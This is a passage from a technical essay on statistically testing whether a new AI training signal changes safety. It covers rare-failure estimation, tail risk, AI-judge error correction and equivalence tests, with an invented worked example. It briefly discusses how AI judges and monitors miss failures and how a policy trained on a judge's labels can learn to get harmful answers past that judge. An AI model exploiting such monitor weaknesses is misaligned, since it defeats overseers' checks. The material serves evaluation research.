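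In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. An evaluator using this method needs the model's weights, which a developer comparing its own policies has.

The main risk is that the less safe version fails in different ways from the real model. If it never gives a certain kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested reweighting on longer pieces of code, where failures can take several forms and some of the estimates were far off.

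Their own method also makes failures more common, measures how often they occur, and then extrapolates to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. With an error of a factor of three, it can distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but it can't show whether a new training signal has doubled the rate.

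### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A policy in use will receive far more prompts than any test contains, and some will be worse than the worst prompt in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse by estimating the elicitation probability of each test prompt and looking at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows.

To do this, they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, extreme value theory suggests that for large $n$

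$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

Say that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase in prompts, and under the formula it keeps shrinking by a third each time:

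| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

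The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts. This assumption fails if users find new uses for the model or attackers adapt to it. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different test set can give a quite different forecast. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Importance sampling can instead estimate the total probability of all answers the judge labels harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks* did this for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest fairly accurately.

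A developer could make this kind of forecast for policies trained on the old and new signals and compare the results. Many forecasts are off by a factor of ten, so only a very large gap would be good evidence that the policies differ.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Importance sampling needs the model's weights, but outside evaluators can often only send prompts and read answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviour under these conditions by splitting it into a series of less rare steps. If $F_1, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

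$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

They applied this to extremely long answers. In one experiment, they sent 1,000 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the tenth that produced the longest answers, all of at least 878 tokens. They then generated variations of these prompts and again kept the top tenth, which raised the threshold to 1,719 tokens. Another round raised it to 8,118. In the last round, about a third of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335$, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 queries, compared with 200 for the easiest cases in the study.

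Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary sampling in four cases and found agreement in all four, but they did not check the rarest events this way. The prompts were artificial, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones for Claude. Changing how the method generated the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in real use.

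The experiments measured only length and repetition, which increase gradually. The method would work less well for harm if answers jumped straight from safe to dangerous, because there would be no intermediate answers to build on. A judge would have to grade how close each answer came to being harmful.

### How bad the worst cases are

A failure rate, like a win rate, ignores how severe each failure is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, takes severity into account by averaging the worst part of the results. If $L$ is the harm score of an answer and $v$ is the score that marks off the worst 5%, then

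$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{95} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L \mid L \ge v\,]$$

If several answers tie at the cut-off, the average includes only as many of them as it takes to make up 5%. The following example shows two policies that each give 100 answers:

| Policy | Harm scores | Mean | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 answers score 2, and 50 score 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 answers score 20, and 95 score 0 | 1 | 20 |

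*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used this measure to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored the answers for problems such as bias and unreliable information. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average harm score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower average over its worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78).

The abstract says that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the paper's main table contains no such pair. On these prompts, the mean was a good guide to the tail. Ranking the 11 models by their worst 5% gives the same order as ranking them by the mean, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. That swap may be noise, because the worst 5% contains only about 45 prompts, and the researchers warn that models with similar results are often impossible to tell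 apart.

CVaR can also add no information beyond the mean when failures are very rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a harm score of 20 and the others score zero. The mean is 0.02. The worst 5% consists of 50 answers, one of which is harmful, so its average is 0.4. If the failure rate doubles, both numbers double. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that CVaR moves exactly with the mean whenever imperfect outcomes are rarer than the chosen tail.

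An evaluator can use a narrower tail, such as the worst 0.1%, but then only ten of 10,000 test answers fall in it. Calculating CVaR within a high-stakes slice is usually better, because failures there are common enough for their severity to affect the result.

### Mistakes by the judge

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so these methods usually depend on an AI judge. When failures are rare, even a good judge can report a rate that consists mostly of its own mistakes. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harmful answers, $s$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The judge will report a rate of

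$$r = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

If 0.1% of a policy's answers are harmful, a judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of safe ones will flag 1.09% of answers overall. For a policy that is harmful twice as often, it will flag 1.18%. Detecting this difference takes about 220,000 answers from each policy, compared with 23,500 for a perfect judge.

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation for the true rate:

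$$\hat\theta = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0109 - 0.01)/(0.9 - 0.01)$, or 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges, with $s$ and $f$ estimated from answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The paper also shows when an uncorrected result is too high or too low. The judge in the example overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

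A correction for rare failures needs an extremely accurate estimate of $f$. If the judge flags 0.9% of safe answers but the evaluator believes it flags 1%, the corrected failure rate is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often AI systems recommend items that do not exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

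Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. With $n$ answers labelled by the judge, and human labels on $m_0$ safe and $m_1$ harmful answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

When $\theta$ is tiny, the last term almost disappears, so nearly all the human labels should go to safe answers. Even so, with 1,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the example extends about 0.7 percentage points either way, seven times the true rate. Narrowing it to 0.05 points either way would take about 190,000 labels. Ignoring the judge and having people label a random sample of answers would give the same precision with about 15,000 labels.

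At such low rates, it takes less work to have people check only the answers that the judge flags. In the example, the judge would flag about 109 of 10,000 answers, and a reviewer would find about nine harmful ones. Dividing nine by 0.9, the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, gives the correct total of ten. Because the review removes false alarms, the evaluator only needs to know what share of harmful answers the judge misses. To measure that share, people can label harmful answers collected from difficult prompts, provided the judge performs about equally well on those prompts and the ones in the evaluation.

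*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of conversations, the judge reported no defects at all, so there was nothing to correct. If a judge catches a share $s$ of failures and reports none in $n$ answers, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about $3/(sn)$ rather than $3/n$. For a judge that catches a fifth of failures, reporting none in 2,000 answers is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.75%.

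### One judge for two policies

When a judge evaluates both policies, its mistakes cancel out only if it makes the same mistakes on both. Policies trained on different signals may write in different styles, and a judge might, for instance, flag blunt answers more readily.

Suppose both policies give harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from each. It also wrongly flags 1% of A's safe answers and 1.2% of B's. An evaluator who measured the false alarm rate only on A and used it to correct both results would estimate a harm rate of 0.1% for A and 0.32% for B. The new training signal would appear to have tripled the rate of harm, even though it had changed only the style of the answers.

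Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind in real data. He compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on benchmark questions and summarised the judge's quality as

$$J = s - f$$

with $s$ and $f$ now referring to correct and incorrect answers. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and one that guesses has a $J$ of 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when it judged Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when it judged Gemma's. In the biology comparison, using one correction for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference. Even if that difference is not statistically significant, he warns, a shared correction may be unsafe.

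The risk is greater if the judge is the same model that supplied the AI labels. A policy trained on those labels learns to write answers that this model rates highly, including some harmful ones. The judge may then miss more failures from the AI-trained policy than from the human-trained one. A developer can guard against this by using a judge from a different model family and having people label a separate sample of answers from each policy.

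## Testing for equivalence instead of failing to find a difference

Finding no statistically significant difference between two policies does not show that their training signals are interchangeable, because a small or noisy test will usually miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, a developer first states how large a difference would matter and then has to show that the true difference is smaller.

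### What a non-significant result leaves open

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. If that evidence is weak, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. Suppose model B wins 47 of 100 comparisons with model A. The 95% confidence interval for B's win rate runs from 37% to 57%. It includes 50%, so the result is not significant, but it also includes 40%, at which B would lose three comparisons for every two it won.

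Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Developers who treat "no significant difference" as a pass also have a reason to test less, because a real difference is more likely to go undetected with 100 prompts than with 10,000.

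With enough data, a test can rule out every difference larger than a chosen margin, though no test can show that a difference is exactly zero.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which comes from drug research. Lakens explains that researchers there sometimes want to show that a cheaper new drug works as well as an existing one. A developer who wants to replace human labels with cheaper AI labels has a similar problem.

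Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the new policy and the old one, and let $m$ be the margin. TOST starts from the assumption that the policies differ by at least the margin, and tries to reject it:

$$H_0: \Delta \le -m \ \text{ or } \ \Delta \ge m \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: -m < \Delta < m$$

If $d$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, the evaluator calculates

$$T_1 = \frac{d + m}{SE}, \qquad T_2 = \frac{d - m}{SE}$$

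In a large sample, $T_1$ above 1.645 is evidence that the new policy is not worse by the margin or more, and $T_2$ below −1.645 is evidence that it is not better by the margin or more. The policies count as equivalent only if both conditions hold. For small samples, *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (2016) replaces 1.645 with a larger value from the t distribution.

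An evaluator can get the same answer by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% error rate. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once.

The table shows four possible results of a head-to-head comparison. The developer has decided in advance to treat any win rate between 45% and 55% as equivalent to a tie.

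| Comparisons | B's win rate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.0% | 38.8–55.2% | 37.2–56.8% | No | No |
| 2,500 | 49.5% | 47.9–51.1% | 47.5–51.5% | No | Yes |
| 2,500 | 47.5% | 45.9–49.1% | 45.5–49.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 2,500 | 44.0% | 42.4–45.6% | 42.1–45.9% | Yes | No |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result for the first two rows, although only the second is evidence that the models are about equally preferred. In the third row, B is almost certainly a little worse than A, but the difference is smaller than the developer decided would matter.

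### When the new signal may be better

A non-inferiority test uses only $T_1$. It can show that the new policy is not worse by more than the margin, and it allows the new policy to be better by any amount.

The same data can pass a non-inferiority test and fail an equivalence test. In the Google experiment, the RLAIF policy's harmless rate was 12 points higher than the RLHF policy's. The RLAIF policy would easily pass a non-inferiority test on that measure, but it would fail an equivalence test with any margin below 12 points, because the two signals clearly had different effects.

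The right test therefore depends on what the developer wants to claim. A non-inferiority test is enough to support the claim that the new policy is no less safe, but to claim that the signals are interchangeable, the developer has to test in both directions. If an equivalence test fails only because the new policy is too much better, the developer can still report non-inferiority, since $T_1$ was one of the two planned tests.

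An improvement on one measure can come with a loss on another. A new policy that refuses every question about medication never recommends a dangerous dose, so it would pass a non-inferiority test on harmful advice. It would probably fail an equivalence test if the old policy sometimes gave harmful advice. But if the old policy almost never did, the new one would pass that test too, and the developer would need a separate test of how often each policy gives a useful answer.

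### Equal scores with different answers

Compressing a language model stores its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Companies that do this usually cite a small difference in average benchmark accuracy as evidence that nothing important has changed. Developers who replace a training signal make a very similar argument.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 paired comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark task. The median churn, here the share of items that only one of the two models got right, was 12.0%. The median difference in accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points.

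In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions. The compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had answered correctly and 34 right that the original had missed, so a third of the results changed.

Singh also applied TOST with a margin of 2 points. About 7% of the 1,707 comparisons showed equivalence and 23% showed a significant difference, including a few that showed both. The other 71% showed neither because the evaluations were too small or too noisy. Many of these comparisons involve 2023 models compressed by volunteers, and the rest come from a single company, so the percentages describe the publicly available results, not compression in general.

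Singh then audited published claims that a compressed model is about as good as its original. He found 16 eligible claims in research papers, model descriptions and software documentation:

- None declared a margin in advance.
- None released item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim.
- Ten gave no number with the claim, only words such as "negligible".
- Five reported too little for anyone to assess them numerically.

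Small samples were a less common problem. Singh estimated that ten of the 11 claims he could assess rested on enough items for a test with a 2-point margin. He complains that readers can't check the claims, but he doesn't call any of them false.

Passing an equivalence test on accuracy would not rule out churn, so the developer has to report churn as well and look at which items changed.

### How many items a paired test needs

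In a separate experiment, Singh compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one compressed with a method called GPTQ and the other with a method called AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. GPTQ's accuracy was 74.28% and AWQ's was 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 percentage points. On average, GPTQ alone was right on 9.12% of the problems and AWQ alone was right on 8.54%, so churn was 17.66%.

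The number of items needed for an equivalence test depends on this churn. Score each item +1 if only the AWQ version is right, −1 if only the GPTQ version is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the difference in accuracy, $\Delta$. The squared score is 1 on every item where the results differ and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the churn, $p_d$. The variance of the score is therefore $p_d - \Delta^2$, which is almost the same as $p_d$ when the difference is small. With $n$ items,

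$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}}$$

TOST succeeds if the observed difference is less than $m - 1.645\,SE$ from zero. If the true difference is zero, the chance of success is

$$\text{power} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{SE} - 1.645\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula applies as long as $m$ is larger than $1.645\,SE$. For 80% power, $\Phi$ has to equal 0.90, which requires $m/SE = 1.645 + 1.282$. Solving for $n$ gives

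$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p_d}{m^2} = \frac{8.56 \times 0.1766}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}780$$

Singh's paper gives a lower figure, 2,730, because its formula uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. With 0.842, each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of success. The tests never fail together at this sample size, so their 20% risks of failure add up, and both succeed only 60% of the time. Lakens's formula splits a total 20% risk between the two tests, 10% each, which gives the 1.282 used here.

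The lower figure is correct for a non-inferiority test, which needs only one of the two tests to succeed. The table shows how both requirements change with the margin, at 17.66% churn, 80% power and no true difference:

| Margin | Items for non-inferiority | Items for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10,920 | 15,120 |
| 2 points | 2,730 | 3,780 |
| 5 points | 437 | 605 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. A true difference between the two versions also increases that number, because it is closer to the margin than zero is. If the versions differed by 0.58 points, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would need about 5,400 items.

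The 1,000 problems in Singh's experiment were far too few to establish equivalence from a single run of each version. At this level of churn, the 90% interval would extend 2.2 points either side of the observed difference, so it couldn't fit inside a 2-point margin even if the observed difference were zero.

The corrected formula raises all of Singh's required sample sizes by about 39%. At the median churn across his 1,707 comparisons, a 2-point margin requires about 2,570 items instead of 1,855. The correction also affects one claim in his audit. The paper that introduced GPTQ used 1,838 items to support that claim, which Singh found was enough at the lowest churn rate he considered but not at the median. With the corrected formula, even the lowest rate requires about 1,890 items, slightly more than the paper used.

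Pairing greatly reduces the number of problems these tests need, so two policies should answer the same prompts. If the evaluator gave each version a different random set, the test would need about 8,240 problems per version instead of 3,780 shared ones. The reduction is greatest when churn is low, and churn has little to do with how difficult the questions are. In Singh's data, models disagreed with their originals on 14.0% of items in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on only 4.8% of items in GPQA, a harder science test. MMLU therefore needs almost three times as many items as GPQA.

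A developer can estimate churn in a pilot with a few hundred prompts. Policies trained on different signals will probably have higher churn than a compressed model and its original, although some of that churn will be noise.

### More prompts cannot replace more training runs

GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh repeated the GSM8K comparison with five different samples, giving both methods the same text each time. GPTQ's lead over AWQ was 2.2, 1.6, −2.3, 0.2 and 1.2 points. A single run could have put either method ahead by more than 2 points. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the winner depended on the sample.

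If the five results are treated as five observations, the 90% interval for the average lead on these problems runs from −1.1 to 2.3 points. Because the upper end is above 2 points, the interval does not establish equivalence at that margin. It is wide partly because, with only five observations, the multiplier is 2.13 instead of 1.645.

Policies trained with different random seeds vary too, as the experiments with reward models showed. Suppose a developer trains one policy on human labels and one on AI labels, and the two pass an equivalence test on 10,000 prompts. The test supports a claim about those two policies, but the next pair might differ by more. To make a claim about the labels, the developer has to train several policies on each kind of label and include the variation between runs in the standard error. Testing on more prompts measures each policy more precisely but does not reduce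 this variation.

### Equivalence tests on safety benchmarks

Some researchers have already used equivalence tests to check whether a change affects safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that organises how a model works on a task. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer before the first revises it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

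Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 points before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 answers. The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points, with the 90% interval in brackets. Bold results are equivalent to using the model directly.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | **−0.21 (−0.72 to 0.31)** | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
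| Sycophancy | **0.28 (−1.13 to 1.70)** | 2.06 (0.85 to 3.31) | 0.24 (−1.54 to 2.07) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | **0.63 (−0.06 to 1.29)** | 4.13 (3.20 to 5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| Refusing only when appropriate (XSTest/OR-Bench) | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | **−0.48 (−1.24 to 0.28)** | 6.68 (5.04 to 8.35) |

Four of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence. Eight would pass a non-inferiority test with the same margin, because several scaffolds improved a score by too much to count as equivalent. The sycophancy result for map-reduce is inconclusive because the estimate is close to zero but the interval extends just beyond the margin. Some of the large losses under map-reduce may come from the measurement, because splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options from its parts.

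When Gringras pooled the four benchmarks, both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold reduced the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Both reductions were statistically significant but equivalent to no change within a margin of 2 points. For ReAct, the 90% interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30. The interval excludes zero, so there was probably a real loss, but all of it is inside the margin. Each setup had about 15,000 answers, enough to detect a loss much smaller than the margin.

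Whether such a loss is negligible depends on the use. For ReAct, it means about one more unsafe answer per 133 questions. That may be acceptable on a test of common misconceptions, but it would be hard to accept in an emergency service.

The pooled result for the multi-agent scaffold also hides large changes on individual benchmarks. Its score fell by 7.55 points on bias and rose by 4.13 on misconceptions and 2.06 on sycophancy. The overall result on a single benchmark can also hide differences between models. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, while the overall change was 0.24.

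### When almost nothing changes

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model propose the next words for the larger model to accept or replace. If the larger model always chooses its most likely word, this should not change the final text, apart from small rounding effects.

Kadadekar compared three models with and without speculative decoding on 953 prompts about safety and general knowledge. With a margin of 3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed the equivalence test. He attributes the other two results to the formula, which breaks down when both versions have identical scores at the top of the scale.

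The item-by-item results are stronger evidence than the number of passes. With one of the two methods for accepting proposed words, only two to four of the 953 results changed for each model. Even if all four had changed in the same direction, the difference would be 0.4 points and the 90% interval would stay within 1 point of zero. Kadadekar also trained the smaller model to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 outputs from the larger model remained identical, so no margin is needed to show equivalence, at least for the prompts tested.

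The separate benchmarks provide weaker evidence. One of them has 100 harmful requests. Even if none of the results changed, up to 3% of results on similar requests could still change, with 95% confidence, so 100 requests are barely enough for a 3-point margin. The usual formula would miss this uncertainty because it would give a standard error of zero.

One of the reported passes also looks wrong. In a later experiment that changed the numerical precision, one model's score differed by 2.7 points, and Kadadekar recorded this as equivalent within 3, which leaves only 0.3 points for uncertainty. Even if every prompt whose score changed moved in the same direction, the 90% interval would need about 7,900 independent prompts to fit inside the margin, and the whole run for that model had 4,006 samples across several tasks. Kadadekar seems to have compared the estimate with the margin, but the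 test requires the whole interval to fit.

When a developer changes a training signal, the new policy will word most answers differently, and many more results will change.

### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

An equivalence test is only as convincing as its margin. Researchers usually choose their own, for quite different reasons.

Gringras chose a margin of 2 points because he thought it was the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. This is the most relevant kind of reason for choosing a margin, because it is based on the practical consequences of a real difference. The result still depends on the margin. Going by the intervals in the table, one of his 12 comparisons would be equivalent with a margin of 1 point, four with 2 points, five with 3 and six with 5.

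Other researchers choose a margin by comparing it with a known difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points for a group of eight similar models, because that group differed from another by 30 to 48 points. A 5-point difference is small by comparison, but that does not show it is harmless. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses 10 points because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. All 12 models tested for equivalence passed, although four had significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may suit puzzles, but a developer could not reuse it for medical advice.

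Disagreement between raters is another common basis for the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. The Statistical Turing Test also bases its margin on differences between humans. But disagreement about single items is a weak reason to ignore a difference in the average. Two raters may score the same translation ten points apart through random error, but most of that error disappears when researchers average thousands of scores, so a 3-point difference that remains could be real and important.

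Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a margin set it to the smallest effect they have the resources to test. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This may be reasonable in exploratory psychology, but it is dangerous for safety tests because a smaller test gets a wider margin. With 100 emergency prompts and 10% churn, the margin would be about 9 percentage points. A developer who can't run enough prompts to test an acceptable margin should report that the test was inconclusive.

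Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results. *PRISM* (2026) added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main outcomes were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper calls the analysis exploratory because of the timing. Singh's audit shows how much the choice of margin can matter. When he used companies' reported differences as their margins, the number of claims with too few items rose from one to five. He later withdrew that reading because a measured result is not a standard set in advance.

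When nobody has justified a margin, researchers can report the smallest difference that their data rule out. Zhang and Yang (2026) do this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which examines what happens when a newer version of an AI judge replaces an older one. They gave both versions the same facts about research proposals to see whether this would bring the two versions' scores closer together. The data ruled out any effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more, and readers can decide whether a smaller effect would matter.

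Their study also shows why a margin on the average score is not enough. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. A developer using the new version as a rater would lose most of the information about which proposals were better. The change in the average score would not reveal this, so the developer would also need a margin for changes in the ranking.

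One software company in Singh's audit declined to name a margin because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". That is fair, but a developer who replaces a training signal makes the choice for every user. The developer also saves money if the replacement passes, so it has a reason to prefer a wide margin. The margin would be more credible if people who understand the consequences, such as emergency doctors for medical advice, helped set it and the developer published it before the test.

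They would also have to consider how common failures already are. Gringras notes that a 2-point change means something different when 98% of answers are safe than when 70% are. A fall from 70% to 68% increases the number of unsafe answers by about 7%, while a fall from 98% to 96% doubles it. If 99.9% of answers are safe, a 2-point margin would allow almost 21 times as many unsafe answers.

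## A worked test of one replacement, slice by slice

The case in this section and its results are invented. A developer wants to replace human preference labels with AI labels for a general assistant. It trains one policy on each kind of label and asks people to compare them. People prefer the policy trained on AI labels in 1,000 of 2,000 comparisons. The 90% interval for its average win rate runs from 48% to 52%, which passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points.

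The developer then picks ten slices before generating any answers to test. It picks some because a mistake there could seriously hurt someone, and others because the human and AI labels often differed on them.

| Slice | What counts as a failure | Old policy's failure rate | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | Ignores part of the request | 8% | 10% |
| Programming | Code does not work | 20% | 22% |
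| General knowledge | Factual error | 6% | 8% |
| Mathematics | Wrong answer | 10% | 12% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refuses to help | 5% | 7% |
| Medication doses | Recommends a dangerous dose | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Medical emergencies | Advises waiting | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourages it or describes a method | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Violence and weapons | Gives usable help | 0.1% | 0.2% |
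| Household chemicals and electricity | Gives instructions that could kill | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The developer includes a slice of harmless requests to catch a policy that avoids dangerous answers by refusing too much. The developer only wants to show that the new policy is not much worse in any slice, so it uses non-inferiority tests. These can justify a release but not a claim that the signals are interchangeable. A real developer would also train several policies on each kind of label.

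### A margin for rare harm

In the first five slices, the developer lets the failure rate rise by up to 2 percentage points. An increase from 20% to 22% in programming is noticeable but tolerable. In the high-stakes slices, the same margin would allow 21 times as many dangerous answers, so the developer uses a relative margin there and requires that the failure rate not double.

Medical researchers also use relative margins. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes explain in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) that the traditional criterion requires a new treatment to preserve a substantial proportion of the existing treatment's effect. Suppose the assistant gave dangerous answers 1% of the time before preference training, and human labels reduced this to 0.1%. A new policy that preserved half of that improvement would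 give dangerous answers 0.55% of the time, far above the developer's limit. To keep the rate below 0.2%, it would have to preserve about 90% of the improvement.

If $p$ is the old failure rate and $m$ is the largest increase allowed, the usual formula for the number of responses from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

This gives 80% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level, if the two policies are equally safe. With $p$ and $m$ both equal to 0.001, $n$ is about 12,400. A stricter margin is much more expensive:

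| Largest increase allowed in a 0.1% failure rate | Responses per model |
|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 12,400 |
| 50% | 49,400 |
| 25% | 198,000 |

Doubling is a lenient limit for advice about suicide, and the developer chose it partly because it could not afford a stricter one.

### Too few failures for the usual formula

In 12,400 responses, a policy with a failure rate of 0.1% will fail about 12 times. The formula relies on a normal approximation that is poor for such small counts. It also treats the margin of 0.1 points as known, although the developer has to measure the old policy's failure rate too.

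An exact test avoids both problems because it uses only the failures. If the new policy fails twice as often as the old one and both give the same number of responses, about two thirds of all failures will come from the new policy. The new policy passes if its share is clearly below two thirds. With 25 failures in total, it passes if it has 12 or fewer, because a policy that failed twice as often would have so few only about 4% of the time. But with 25 failures, a new policy that is as safe as the old one would pass only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 60 failures, or 30,000 responses per policy.

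A developer that already knows the old policy's failure rate precisely, for example from millions of earlier responses, needs fewer new responses. It can generate 12,400 from the new policy alone and approve the slice if no more than 16 are failures. A new policy as safe as the old one would pass about 87% of the time. This only works if the new prompts are as difficult as the earlier ones and the judge is equally strict.

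Both calculations assume that failures are independent. If a few prompts cause most of the failures, ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts give less information than one answer to each of 30,000.

### Why every slice has to pass

The developer will release the new policy only if it passes in all ten slices, so that a good result in programming can't make up for a bad one in medication.

The developer doesn't need to correct for running ten tests. A correction is often needed because each test adds a chance of a false alarm, but here the new policy must pass all ten to be approved. Suppose it gives dangerous doses twice as often. It would then pass the medication test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other nine can only make a mistaken approval less likely.

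The cost of this rule is that it often rejects good policies. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a policy that is equally safe in every slice passes all ten only

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

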